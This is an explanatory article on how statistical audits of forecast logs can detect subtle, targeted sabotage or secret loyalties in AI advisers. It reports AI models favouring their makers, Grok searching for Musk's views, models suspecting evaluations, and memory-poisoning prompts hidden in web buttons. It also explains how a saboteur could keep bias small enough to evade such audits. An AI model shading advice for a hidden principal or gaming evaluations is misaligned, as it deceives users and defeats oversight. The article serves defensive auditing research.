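# Statistical auditing for subtle, targeted sabotage in AI advice

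## What the audit has to find

A statistical audit of advice compares an adviser's past forecasts and recommendations with later events, and looks for errors that lean in one direction where somebody stands to gain. Economists have long run such tests on published forecasts and stock analysts' ratings. The same tests could in principle be applied to large language models, which companies and governments now use for advice. Sabotage is difficult to detect when the adviser is accurate almost everywhere and skewed in only one narrow area.

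Suppose a manufacturer asks an AI system 2,000 yes/no questions a year, such as whether a shipment will arrive late or a customer will cancel. The system answers with probabilities, and the outcomes become known within weeks. One hundred of the questions concern late deliveries by a single supplier. For those, the system states a probability of 30 percent when its honest estimate is 35 percent. It gives its honest estimate on the other 1,900. If the manufacturer looks for a second supplier whenever the risk of lateness exceeds one third, this five-point difference lets the first supplier keep orders it would otherwise have lost, though it would be trivial for most purchases.

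Here, "adviser" means the AI system or, in older studies, the human analysts. The output record is the dated log of questions, forecasts or recommendations, and later outcomes, and it contains nothing about the model's inner workings. Targeted sabotage is deliberate distortion of advice in chosen contexts only, such as questions about this one supplier. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI systems, instead uses "sabotage" for attacks that make a model generally worse and "subversion" for attacks that make it serve the attacker's interests. Under those definitions, the supplier's case would be subversion. Banerjee and Aarne think general degradation is fairly easy to catch with performance benchmarks, but these don't help the manufacturer, whose adviser is sound on 95 percent of the questions.

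### Error, honest bias and sabotage

Every forecaster makes random errors. The adviser might put one shipment at 38 percent and another at 32 when the correct figure for both is 35, but over many shipments these errors cancel out. A bias is a systematic error, so it does not cancel out. Most biases are honest, meaning that nobody intended them, and language models have many such biases.

Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, give an unusually clean example. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 for six-month forecasts on nearly 5,000 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. ChatGPT's share-price predictions were on average about 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, or 12.5 percent of the average actual price, and they were less accurate. The likely cause was limited American news coverage, though someone who saw only the forecasts and the prices might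 suspect that ChatGPT had been tuned to talk up Chinese shares. American media carry little news about many of these firms, and ChatGPT was most optimistic where they carried least of the bad news. When Cao and colleagues added summaries of two years of Chinese news to the prompt, the gap between the models disappeared. They also tested invented firms with Chinese-sounding names and found no gap, which is evidence against a built-in bias toward Chinese companies.

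In that study, ChatGPT leaned pessimistic instead when US coverage had missed the good news about a firm. Outsiders generally cannot inspect training data, so they cannot predict which way an unintended bias will point, and an auditor cannot rule out innocent explanations merely because an error benefits someone. Some biases have no obvious beneficiary. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, cites studies in which models acting as investment advisers kept recommending the same asset class to quite different users.

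Other tilts do have a beneficiary, but their cause can still be unclear. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had judge models grade how favourable each answer was. They then estimated how much more favourable each company's models were to their own maker, after adjusting for some models being more favourable in general and some stories being worse than others. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (total favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. They found no evidence of favouritism in Alibaba's, Meta's or Google's models. They argue that a tilt of this size would not be noticed in ordinary use and takes a fairly large statistical test to detect.

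Finke and Casper say their experiment does not reveal what causes the tilt. A company may have trained its models to protect its reputation. The tilt may also be accidental, for instance if the training text included material written by the company's own staff. Or a model may have acquired the tendency by itself, because protecting its maker helps preserve the model. Deliberate training would be sabotage, while an accidental tilt from staff-written text would be honest bias. The self-acquired tendency fits neither label well, since nobody at the company intended it but the distortion still serves a purpose. All three causes could produce the same scores.

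The supplier example also shows that comparing forecasts with outcomes tests an adviser's accuracy, and that the auditor needs a further step to judge its honesty. The log records the stated 30 percent and, some weeks later, whether the shipment was late, but not the adviser's honest estimate of 35 percent. The example assumes that this estimate was correct, so about 35 of the 100 shipments arrive late. If the true rate was 30 percent, the sabotaged forecasts would match the outcomes, and the comparison would clear a dishonest adviser. If the adviser honestly estimated 30 percent and was wrong, the same comparison would cast suspicion on an innocent one.

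### Noise, false alarms and power

Whether an auditor can detect the shading depends on three quantities: the size of the bias, the target share, and the noise in outcomes. The bias here is five points. The target share, the fraction of all records that fall in the sabotaged context, is 100 in 2,000, or 5 percent. The noise is large for yes/no events. A shipment is either late or on time, so a single outcome cannot show whether the right forecast was 30 percent or 35 percent.

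Suppose a gambler suspects that a coin lands heads too often, and tosses it 100 times. The gambler starts by assuming that the coin is fair, just as an audit starts from the hypothesis of no bias, and checks how badly the tosses fit that assumption. A fair coin gives 50 heads on average but seldom exactly 50. The standard error measures how far the count typically strays from its average. For *n* tosses with a chance *p* of heads, it equals √(*np*(1 − *p*)), which here is 5 heads. With a fair coin, the count falls within one standard error of the average, between 45 and 55 heads, about 73% of the time, and within two, between 40 and 60, about 96% of the time.

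Before the first toss, the gambler needs to set a rule, which here is to call the coin crooked if it lands heads at least 59 times. A fair coin does this about 4 percent of the time. That is the false-alarm rate, the probability that the test flags a coin (or an adviser) with no bias. A crooked coin with a 55 percent chance of heads reaches 59 only about 24 percent of the time. That is the test's power, the probability that it detects a bias of a given size. Power depends on the size of the bias. If the coin has a 70 percent chance of heads, the same rule detects the bias more than 99 percent of the time.

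Lowering the bar to 56 heads would catch the slightly crooked coin 46 times in 100, but it would also flag a fair coin nearly 14 times in 100. Only more tosses improve both rates, and they do so slowly, because halving the standard error as a percentage of tosses takes four times as many tosses. A pass is also weak evidence that a coin is fair, since about three in four of the slightly crooked coins pass under the stricter rule.

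If the adviser's forecasts are right, each of the supplier's 100 shipments independently has a 30 percent chance of being late. The auditor therefore expects 30 late shipments, with a standard error of about 4.6. Because of the shading, the true expected number is 35, about one standard error higher. An adviser whose 30 percent forecasts were honest and accurate would still see 35 or more late shipments about one time in six, so that result wouldn't be fair grounds for an accusation. Reliably determining whether an adviser has a five-point bias takes far more than 100 records.

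That is the position of an auditor who already suspects this supplier. An auditor who has no suspect and pools all the forecasts is much worse off. If the other forecasts also sit near 30 percent, the auditor should expect about 600 events out of 2,000 over the year, with a standard error of about 20, and the sabotage adds five. The formula also understates the noise a little, because it treats outcomes as independent, when one port strike can delay a dozen shipments together.

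A saboteur can do the same calculations. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional 2028 scenario in which Chinese intelligence operatives corrupt an AI coding assistant and keep the rate of planted flaws low enough to pass for the usual mistakes in AI-written software. A five-point shift on one supplier applies the same idea to advice.

### Why anyone expects such behaviour

Companies were paying to distort software's advice years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco maker of electronic health records software, took kickbacks from drug companies for adding clinical decision support, the on-screen guidance doctors see while treating a patient, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The company settled in January 2020 and admitted that the scheme aimed to increase opioid prescriptions,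 according to the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General (2020).

Companies now try to influence AI assistants without involving the assistants' makers. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes web buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" that carry a hidden instruction. Clicking one may add an instruction to the assistant's memory to treat a certain company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count doesn't show how often the prompts worked, but it leaves little doubt about the motive. The reward for slightly biasing an assistant's advice also grows with the number of people who receive it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* makes this point about US government offices, which use the same few models for background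 research and memo drafts, so a slight bias reaches all of them.

A more ambitious attacker would build the preference into the model itself. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The paper calls that actor the principal, who could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds in its summary that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose, which distinguishes it from unintentional bias.

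The paper sorts such loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth ranges from loyalties that need a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to those where the model continually judges from context whether to act. Action-space breadth ranges from one act fixed in advance to whatever actions the model judges useful. The resulting research agenda includes building models with known loyalties for study, testing existing defences on them, and finding out which attacks are practical. It also covers the risk that an attacker corrupts the safety tools, and methods for detecting and removing a loyalty after training.

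The supplier example is narrow on both dimensions, since it involves one context and one act, lowering a probability. A broader loyalty would affect more records but would not necessarily leave a clearer pattern in them. A model that could choose when to act might distort only the forecasts close to the manufacturer's one-third rule, where five points change a decision, and state the rest honestly. In other contexts it might leave a rival supplier off a shortlist, which comparing probabilities with outcomes would not reveal.

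Kwon and colleagues cite Grok 4, a deployed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as evidence that the threat is not remote. The model systematically consulted Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. When users asked it in July 2025 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports. It did not do this when they asked for the best type of mango. The news agency AFP saw it do the same for a question about colonising Mars, according to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, contained no instruction to do this. xAI said that Grok, when asked what it "thought", inferred that it should align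 with the company or with Musk. xAI then rewrote the prompt to require independent analysis.

If that explanation is right, Grok did not have a secret loyalty, because nobody intended one. The case is still useful because it shows a widely used model giving one person's opinions special weight on some topics and behaving normally on others.

It is debatable how close the broader kind of loyalty is. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that such a model could do catastrophic harm only if three conditions held at once. Subtly skewing one supplier's forecasts requires much less of a model. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into models with downloadable weights, and that these loyalties get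 past black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

### What the output record leaves out

An auditor who has only the output record has less information than even a black-box auditor, because they cannot put new questions to the model. They also have no access to its training data or its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The Foundation for American Innovation recounts an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Only teams with the weights and training data succeeded. The team that could only query the model failed, and most third-party auditors have no more access than that team did. Grok's habit came to light because the product displayed its searches and reasoning to users. A log of final answers would have shown, at most, a lean towards Musk's opinions.

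But an outside customer may have only the log, because developers of the leading commercial models don't release the weights or training data. The customer can usually ask further questions, but by the time they become suspicious, the vendor may have replaced the model that gave the advice. Asking about last March's shipments also no longer tests forecasting once the actual figures can be looked up.

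New questions can also look like a test. In the experiment by Finke and Casper, two Claude models voiced this suspicion in at least 23 answers. For each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest and most capable model showed the least, and Finke and Casper could not tell whether newer models are fairer or just better at recognising an evaluation. This doubt largely doesn't apply to the manufacturer's log, because the adviser gave those 2,000 forecasts when the manufacturer was buying parts, not testing the adviser.

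## Testing forecasts against what happened

The simplest audit subtracts each forecast from the outcome and looks for a pattern in the errors. Economists have done this since the 1960s. Their tests rely on forecast efficiency, which means that nobody could have predicted the errors from information available at the time of the forecast.

### Why good forecasts leave no pattern

The outcome *y* is 1 if a shipment arrives late and 0 if it arrives on time, and *f* is the stated probability that it arrives late. The forecast error is *e* = *y* − *f*. With a forecast of 30 percent, a late shipment gives an error of 0.70 and a punctual one gives −0.30. Each error is large, but the errors average zero if 30 percent of such shipments arrive late.

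If *I* is everything the forecaster knew, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average outcome given *I*, written *f* = E[*y* | *I*], where E means "the average of". The expected error given *I* is then E[*y* | *I*] − *f*, which is zero. It is also zero given any single fact in *I*, such as the month, the size of the order or the supplier's name. If errors on one supplier's shipments averaged +0.05, a forecaster who knew the supplier's name could have improved those forecasts by adding 0.05 to each.

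Shading breaks this rule because it makes the favoured supplier's name predict the errors. But the auditor can test only facts in the log, and they must be facts the adviser had. If the manufacturer's buyers knew about a strike at the supplier's plant and never told the adviser, the strike will predict even an honest adviser's errors.

### Tests of the whole record

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, gave economists their standard test. It fits a straight line through the outcomes and the forecasts:

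*y* = α + β*f* + *u*

Here *u* is the part of the outcome that the line leaves unexplained. For an efficient forecast, the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1, and the auditor tests both at once. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. Mincer and Zarnowitz ran this test on forecasts by business economists, banks and magazines, and most of the forecasts failed. One group put annual US consumer spending at $287.6 billion on average between 1953 and 1963, when the actual average was $296.4 billion. This average underestimate accounted for 76 percent of the group's mean squared error.

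A forecaster can fail this test and still be right on average. Suppose someone says 20 percent when the true chance is 25, and 40 percent when it is 35. If the two cases are equally common, the errors cancel. Holden and Peel (1990), in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, showed that an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 guarantee an unbiased forecast, but that a forecast can be unbiased without them. For a simpler test, they write the forecast error as *e* = δ + *v*, where δ is the mean error and *v* is noise, and check whether δ is zero. An auditor can do this by dividing the average error by its standard error. A result beyond about 2 in either direction is suspicious.

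The mean-error test suits the supplier example better because shading pushes all the affected errors in the same direction. The slope is also of little use there, because the auditor can't fit a meaningful line when nearly every forecast is close to 30 percent.

Auditors usually check probability forecasts for calibration. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) defines this as P(*y* = 1 | *p* = *q*) = *q* for every *q*, meaning that a fraction *q* of the events given probability *q* occur. To test it, an auditor groups forecasts with similar probabilities and compares each group's average forecast with how often the event occurred. A common summary, expected calibration error, averages the absolute gaps across groups. It comes out above zero even for a perfectly calibrated adviser, because taking absolute values prevents random gaps from cancelling.

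Checking calibration over the whole record barely detects targeted shading. In the example, the 30 percent group contains 1,900 honest forecasts and 100 shaded ones, so the shading raises the group's rate of lateness only from 30 to 30.25 percent.

Overall accuracy scores are even worse at detecting this sabotage. The most common is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. A five-point bias adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected score on the 100 shaded questions, and 0.000125 to the score on all 2,000. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) scored four of Anthropic's Claude models on resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Their scores ranged from 0.183 to 0.192, a spread about 70 times as large as the sabotage's effect on the overall score, so ranking models by accuracy would not reveal the sabotage.

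### A test for one suspected context

The solution is to split the record. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, show how much difference this can make. The Bank of Korea sets the country's inflation target and also publishes inflation forecasts, so policy considerations could plausibly influence its forecasts. Seong and Lee first ran the ordinary mean-error test and found no significant bias at the 5 percent level for any horizon up to four quarters ahead.

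They then separated the forecasts by whether inflation was above or below the target when the Bank made them. Both one quarter and three quarters ahead, the Bank had predicted too much inflation when inflation was below target and too little when it was above. These errors had cancelled out in the pooled average. The samples were small, with 36 forecasts at one quarter and 25 at three, but the split required no guesswork because the target was public. The result does not show that the Bank slanted its forecasts, because officials who sincerely expected their policy to work faster than it did would have made the same errors.

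An audit for sabotage can use the same device, with an indicator for the suspected context in place of the state of the economy:

*e* = *a* + *bT* + *cX* + *u*

- *T* is 1 for records in the suspected context, here the supplier's 100 shipments, and 0 for all others.
- *b* is the extra error in that context, after allowing for the controls. Without shading or any honest bias specific to the context, it is zero. Because the error is the outcome minus the forecast, an adviser who understates the risk of lateness produces a positive *b*.
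- *a* is the average error on the other records when the controls are at their typical values. An adviser who is a little too optimistic about everything has a nonzero *a*, which is no evidence of targeting.
- *X* stands for the controls, meaning other known features of the question that might affect the error, and *c* for their effects. They could include the type of question, the time until the outcome, the stated probability and the supplier's recent record.
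- *u* is the remaining noise, mostly the luck of whether a particular shipment was late.

The controls matter because honest advisers are better at some subjects than others. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did better on geopolitics than on sport, with Brier scores of 0.102 and 0.205. For Claude Opus 4.6, geopolitics was the worst category, at 0.229, though with only 34 questions. Some of these gaps may reflect harder questions, since the Brier score depends on difficulty as well as bias. Still, an auditor who compared forecasts of one supplier's late shipments with unrelated forecasts of customer cancellations could easily mistake a difference between subjects for a difference between suppliers.

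Controls can also hide sabotage. If the favoured supplier is the only one that ships through a certain port, a control for that port will absorb the whole bias, and *b* will not show it. The auditor should also choose *T* before looking at the errors, since almost any record has some subset that looks odd by chance.

The standard errors also have to allow for outcomes that are not independent. Seong and Lee's allow for correlation over time. For shipments, the auditor might group records by week or port.

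The table below shows how the tests perform in the supplier example, assuming independent outcomes and forecasts all near 30 percent. The last column assumes that the auditor looks only for understated risk and accepts a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

| Records tested | Number | Shift in mean error | Standard error | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | 2,000 | 0.0025 | 0.010 | about 8% |
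| The supplier's shipments | 100 | 0.05 | 0.046 | about 30% |

Both rows show the earlier counts of late shipments as fractions of the records tested. The pooled test flags this adviser hardly more often than it would an honest one. Restricting the test to the right supplier makes the shift 20 times as large but the standard error only about 4.5 times as large. Even so, neither test detects the sabotage in a typical year.

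The full regression is almost as precise as the test on the supplier's shipments alone. Without controls, the standard error of *b* is 0.047, because the 1,900 other records give a precise estimate of *a*. Unlike the simpler test, the regression also accounts for a general bias in the adviser's forecasts. Suppose the adviser overstates every risk of lateness by five points, perhaps because its makers trained it to be cautious, and then subtracts five points for the favoured supplier. That supplier's errors average zero and pass the simpler test, though every competitor looks worse than it should. The regression would give *a* = −0.05 and *b* = 0.05.

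### Why honest forecasters fail

Economists have been running these tests for decades, and forecasters with no known reason to deceive anyone often fail them. The best-studied explanation is that mistakes in one direction may hurt the forecaster more than mistakes in the other. A company economist who predicts too much growth may leave the firm with a warehouse of unsold goods, while one who predicts too little may lose it only a few sales.

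Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied 108 participants in a long-running survey of professional forecasters in the United States. Ninety had underpredicted nominal output growth on average, and 29 failed the Mincer–Zarnowitz test at the 5 percent level, where chance alone would produce about five failures. They then dropped the assumption that errors in both directions are equally bad. Instead, they defined the loss as the squared error multiplied by α when the forecast was too low and by 1 − α when it was too high. (This α is unrelated to the intercept above.) When they let α vary between forecasters, the failure rate fell to roughly what chance would produce. Most estimates of α lay between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, the penalty for predicting too much growth is one and a half times the penalty for an error of the same size in the other direction.

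The same formula has an uncomfortable consequence for the supplier example. If the true chance of lateness is *p*, the forecaster picks *f* to minimise *p*α(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)(1 − α)*f*². The solution is

*f* / (1 − *f*) = [α / (1 − α)] × [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

so the forecaster multiplies the true odds by a constant. To turn an honest 35 percent into a stated 30 percent, the forecaster only has to mind overstating the risk about 1.26 times as much as understating it. That is a milder asymmetry than the one and a half times just mentioned, and it produces exactly the shading that the sabotage does.

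The two should differ in where the shading appears. A general dislike of false alarms affects every supplier, so most of it ends up in *a*. But it does not shift all forecasts equally. The same asymmetry takes almost six points off a true risk of 50 percent and only one point off a risk of 5 percent, so it makes sense to include the stated probability among the controls. An asymmetry can also be legitimately specific to one supplier, for instance if that supplier makes a part nobody else sells and a needless search for a replacement would be expensive.

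Elliott and colleagues point out that participants in the survey were never told what their forecasts were for, so some may have reported something other than the average they expected. The manufacturer can remove much of this excuse in advance by instructing its AI adviser to state its probability and leave the manufacturer to weigh the costs of error. If the adviser's forecasts still lean one way, the lean may still be an honest bias, but it is no longer a reasonable response to the question.

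Elliott and colleagues also warn that the standard test can miss a real inefficiency when asymmetric losses offset it. Their own test, which allows for such losses, has little power with the 20 or so forecasts that many participants supplied, so passing it is weak evidence of rationality.

Outcome data can also cause false alarms. In a 1987 paper, *The Irrelevance of Tests for Bias in Series of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Roy Webb pointed out that statistical agencies revise their figures for years, and that economists often judged old forecasts against numbers nobody had at the time. He found that the first official estimates of US inflation in the 1970s were biased predictors of the final figures, so forecasters who relied on them would look biased because of errors in the data. Delivery records have similar problems, because someone has to decide what counts as late, and a dispute over a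 delivery date can change the entry months afterwards. If the supplier reports its own delivery dates, it controls the evidence of the shading it gains from.

Webb also warns that good forecasts can look biased in two other situations. An adviser may sensibly allow for a small chance of a dock strike every week, and in a year without a strike all those forecasts will look too gloomy. The same problem can arise with quantities that wander without returning to a fixed level, as share prices roughly do. Webb simulated 1,000 such series with 100 observations each and used the latest value as the forecast, which is the best possible forecast for such a series. The Mincer–Zarnowitz test should have rejected about 50 of these at the 5 percent level, but it rejected 189 because it fits a line to wandering data. The mean-error test works better here because it uses only the forecast errors, which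 do not wander.

Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, avoided the revision problem by using market rates, which nobody revises. They studied 33 economists from a *Wall Street Journal* panel who had each made at least 20 forecasts. On the mean-error test, seven of them were biased at the 5 percent level in forecasting Treasury bill rates, compared with the one or two expected by chance. But in about half of the surveys, most of the economists erred in the same direction, so one unexpected move in interest rates could make several of them look biased together. Similarly, if an auditor tested five AI advisers over the same quarter, one unexpected event could make several of them look biased.

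### How language models err

Language models have a well-documented honest bias toward over-extrapolation, which means forecasting that recent movements will continue more than they do. Bini, Cong and colleagues tested for it with artificial data in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2025, current version January 2026). They showed models a chart of 40 past values from a random series and asked for the next ones. They had set the series' persistence, or how strongly each value depended on the one before, so they could compare it with the persistence implied by the forecasts.

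The smaller models, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, behaved much like human participants and treated the series as more persistent than it was. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the rational answer. But when Bini and colleagues asked for forecasts five steps ahead, the large models over-extrapolated too, and telling them the type of process behind the series made their next-step forecasts worse. These models are also several generations old. An earlier comparison, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), found a similar difference between models. GPT-3.5 persistently forecast prices too high in a simulated market, while the errors of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro centred near zero.

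The bias persists in a more recent model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba with downloadable weights, and found that its forecast revisions predicted its errors. They also gave it twelve months of returns for large American companies, without names or dates, and asked it to forecast the next month's return. For each extra percentage point of return in the latest month, the model raised its forecast by 0.39 points. After further training on actual returns, a higher latest return slightly lowered its forecast, in line with the tendency of monthly returns to reverse. The training cost a few hundred dollars. Presumably someone could install a bias in much the same way.

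Over-extrapolation can look like sabotage. Suppose the suspected supplier was unusually punctual in the spring, partly by luck. An adviser that over-extrapolates will then understate the supplier's risk of lateness in the summer, and the adviser's errors will be positive, as they would be if the supplier had paid for the bias. The supplier's recent record therefore belongs among the controls. If *b* falls to about zero once the auditor includes that record, over-extrapolation is a better explanation than sabotage.

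*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models and a bookmaker over the tournament's 104 matches. The models made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply. An auditor therefore has to measure each adviser's general calibration before drawing strong conclusions from its errors about one supplier.

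### Events the model may already know

A year yields too few records about one supplier, so an auditor may try to produce more by asking the adviser to "forecast" shipments or share prices from past years. This fails if the training data included the outcomes. A model that has memorised an outcome can state it almost without error, even if it biases its forecasts about the real future. If the model only partly remembers the outcomes, the measured bias may shrink by an unknown amount. A secretly loyal model might also be honest only when it recognises that the answer is on record.

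Gao, Jiang and Yan, who also ran the Qwen experiment, built a test for such contamination in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025). They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The combined probability of "up" and "down" measures the model's confidence that it can recall the answer. On July 28, 2020, the camera company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares soared the next day. Given only Kodak's name, its ticker and the date of the jump, the model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up".

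Gao and colleagues tested whether such memories contaminate forecasts by regressing actual returns on the model's forecast from a news headline, the memory measure and the product of the two. A positive coefficient on the product means that the forecasts predict better where the model remembers more. They found a positive coefficient for returns, and also when the model used companies' earnings calls to predict investment. For dates after the model's training data ended in December 2023, the memory measure fell almost to zero and the effect disappeared. The method requires access to the model's word probabilities, which not every vendor provides.

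Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) asked models for forecasts such as the US interest rate a year ahead, supplied the relevant economic figures, and told them to use no other knowledge from after an earlier cutoff date. They then repeated the request with the same figures but told the models that today's date was far in the future. A model that obeyed the instruction would give the same spread of answers both times, but none of the models they tested did.

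A more common check compares a model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff. Li and colleagues found no sharp drop for the Claude models, but Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this comparison is uninformative. They scored five leading models only on questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no outcome could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions, a pattern that auditors usually attribute to memorisation. The likely reason is that a model's legitimate knowledge goes out of date. They also proved that, without some outside reference, no quantity of forecasts and outcomes can distinguish memorisation from this decline.

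One such reference is the model's exact training cutoff date. Accuracy that comes from forecasting skill should change smoothly as events move past the cutoff, while memorised outcomes stop there, so a sudden jump in errors at that date measures the contamination. Another is a comparable model with an earlier cutoff, which shows how much accuracy would have changed without memorisation. Zhang and Stadie checked both methods by planting known outcomes in one of two otherwise identical models, and the methods recovered what they had planted. In their model of the process, a forecast that moves only halfway from the estimate made without memorisation to the true outcome gains 75 percent of the improvement in Brier score that full memorisation would bring.

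Events after the training cutoff are safe to use only if the model cannot look them up, and many advisers now search the web before answering. The manufacturer's own log avoids the problem of outcomes the model saw in training or looked up, provided that it shows when the adviser gave each forecast and that nobody can edit the entries afterwards. Even in the log, an adviser's honest errors may grow as its training data ages, so the regression should also control for the time since the cutoff. Relying on live records is slow, because the log gains only 100 forecasts a year about the suspected supplier.

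## How bias was found in the advice of stock analysts

Stock analysts have left a much longer record of advice than any one manufacturer could collect, and many of them had a known motive to bias it. An analyst at a brokerage firm follows a group of companies and publishes ratings such as "buy", "hold" or "sell" for investors. Many brokerage firms are also investment banks, which earn fees from those companies for selling their shares to the public or advising them on mergers. An analyst who gave a company an unfavourable rating could lose the bank a client.

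Banks sometimes explicitly pressured analysts to favor clients. Michaely and Womack's *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999) quotes a Morgan Stanley memo, reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in 1992, that called for a policy of making no "negative or controversial comments about our clients". Analysts who helped win share offerings could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of colleagues who did not. But analysts' pay also depended on their reputation, including their rank in a yearly poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions. They therefore had good reason to be accurate about most companies and generous about their bank's clients, which is the pattern that targeted sabotage would produce.

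This gives researchers a natural experiment, in which circumstances have already divided the subjects into groups that can be compared. An affiliated analyst, whose employer has investment-banking business with the company being rated, has a motive to flatter it. An unaffiliated analyst who rates a similar company in the same month has much less motive to do so. However, companies choose their banks, so analysts are not assigned to companies at random, and this makes the results much harder to interpret.

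### The share offerings of 1990 and 1991

Michaely and Womack studied 391 American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 or 1991. Each sale had a lead underwriter, a bank that investigated the company, set the price and found the investors. Regulations stopped the underwriter from publishing opinions on the shares' value for 25 days after the sale. In the following month, the lead underwriters' analysts issued 50 percent more buy recommendations on these companies than analysts at all other firms.

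The recommendations came from First Call, a service that collected brokers' daily notes. Two hundred of the companies received at least one recommendation in their first year on the market. Lead underwriters made 112 of the 214 buy recommendations, and other firms made the remaining 102. There were only three sell recommendations, none from an underwriter.

Michaely and Womack then measured each share's excess return, which is its return minus that of a portfolio of companies of similar size. The last column below shows the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error. As with the mean-error test, a value above about 2 is suspicious.

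| Period | Underwriters' buys | Other firms' buys | Difference / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% | 2.36 |
| Three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% | 1.55 |
| Three months after | +3.6% | +12.5% | 2.43 |
| Six months after | +3.2% | +13.8% | 1.69 |
| Twelve months after | −5.3% | +13.1% | 2.29 |

After a year, the underwriters' picks trailed the others by 18.4 percentage points, though share returns vary so much that even this gap is only 2.29 standard errors. The medians also differed, at −11.6 percent for the underwriters' picks and +3.5 percent for the others, so a few very large winners did not create the gap. When Michaely and Womack adjusted for company size, industry, time since the offering and whether the recommendation was the company's first, the gap fell to 15.5 points, just under two standard errors.

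These results count against the theory that an underwriter's analysts give better advice than outsiders because the underwriter has spent months examining the company. If that were true, investors should react more strongly to these analysts' recommendations, and the shares should do better afterwards. Instead, the initial reaction was weaker, although that difference could be due to chance, and the later returns were worse.

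The first row of the table shows that underwriters tended to recommend shares that had been falling. Michaely and Womack think the underwriters were trying to support the share prices of clients that needed help. However, shares that have risen for several months tend to keep rising for a while, and the adjusted comparison did not account for earlier price movements. Some of the gap may therefore reflect this momentum, which favoured the other firms' picks regardless of what the analysts believed.

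Fourteen brokers had recommended both their own clients and companies that other banks had brought to market. For 12 of the 14, the non-clients did better over the following year. If client status made no difference, non-clients would do better at 12 or more of the brokers less than 1 percent of the time, the same chance as getting 12 or more heads in 14 tosses of a fair coin. Lead underwriters might employ worse analysts or rate everything too highly, but a broker's general skill or optimism affects both of its groups, so it cannot produce this pattern. The regression for the supplier example makes the same separation, putting the adviser's general error into *a* and only the extra error for one supplier into *b*.

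The count gives a broker with a handful of recommendations the same weight as one with dozens. All 14 brokers operated in the same market, so their results were not fully independent. The count also does not show why the brokers did worse on their own clients.

### Why honest analysts might do the same

A company worth $20 a share might ask five banks for a valuation and get honest estimates of $17, $18, $20, $22 and $23. The average is right, but the company hires the bank that estimated $23. That bank's analyst then recommends the shares, sincerely believing they are cheap. If most companies choose this way, affiliated analysts as a group will overrate their clients even though none of them has deliberately distorted an estimate. Economists call this the winner's curse, or selection bias.

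The same thing could happen with AI advisers. A retailer might test five honest models and deliberately install the one whose accidental errors lead it to rate the retailer's products highest.

Another honest explanation is psychological. Analysts who helped bring a company to market may see it as special and fail to consider how such offerings usually turn out. They may also be anchored to the offering price, so that an analyst who thought the shares were worth $18 will find them attractive at $14. About half of the underwriters' recommendations were for shares that had fallen more than 20 percent since the first day of trading, which fits anchoring and deliberate support for a client equally well.

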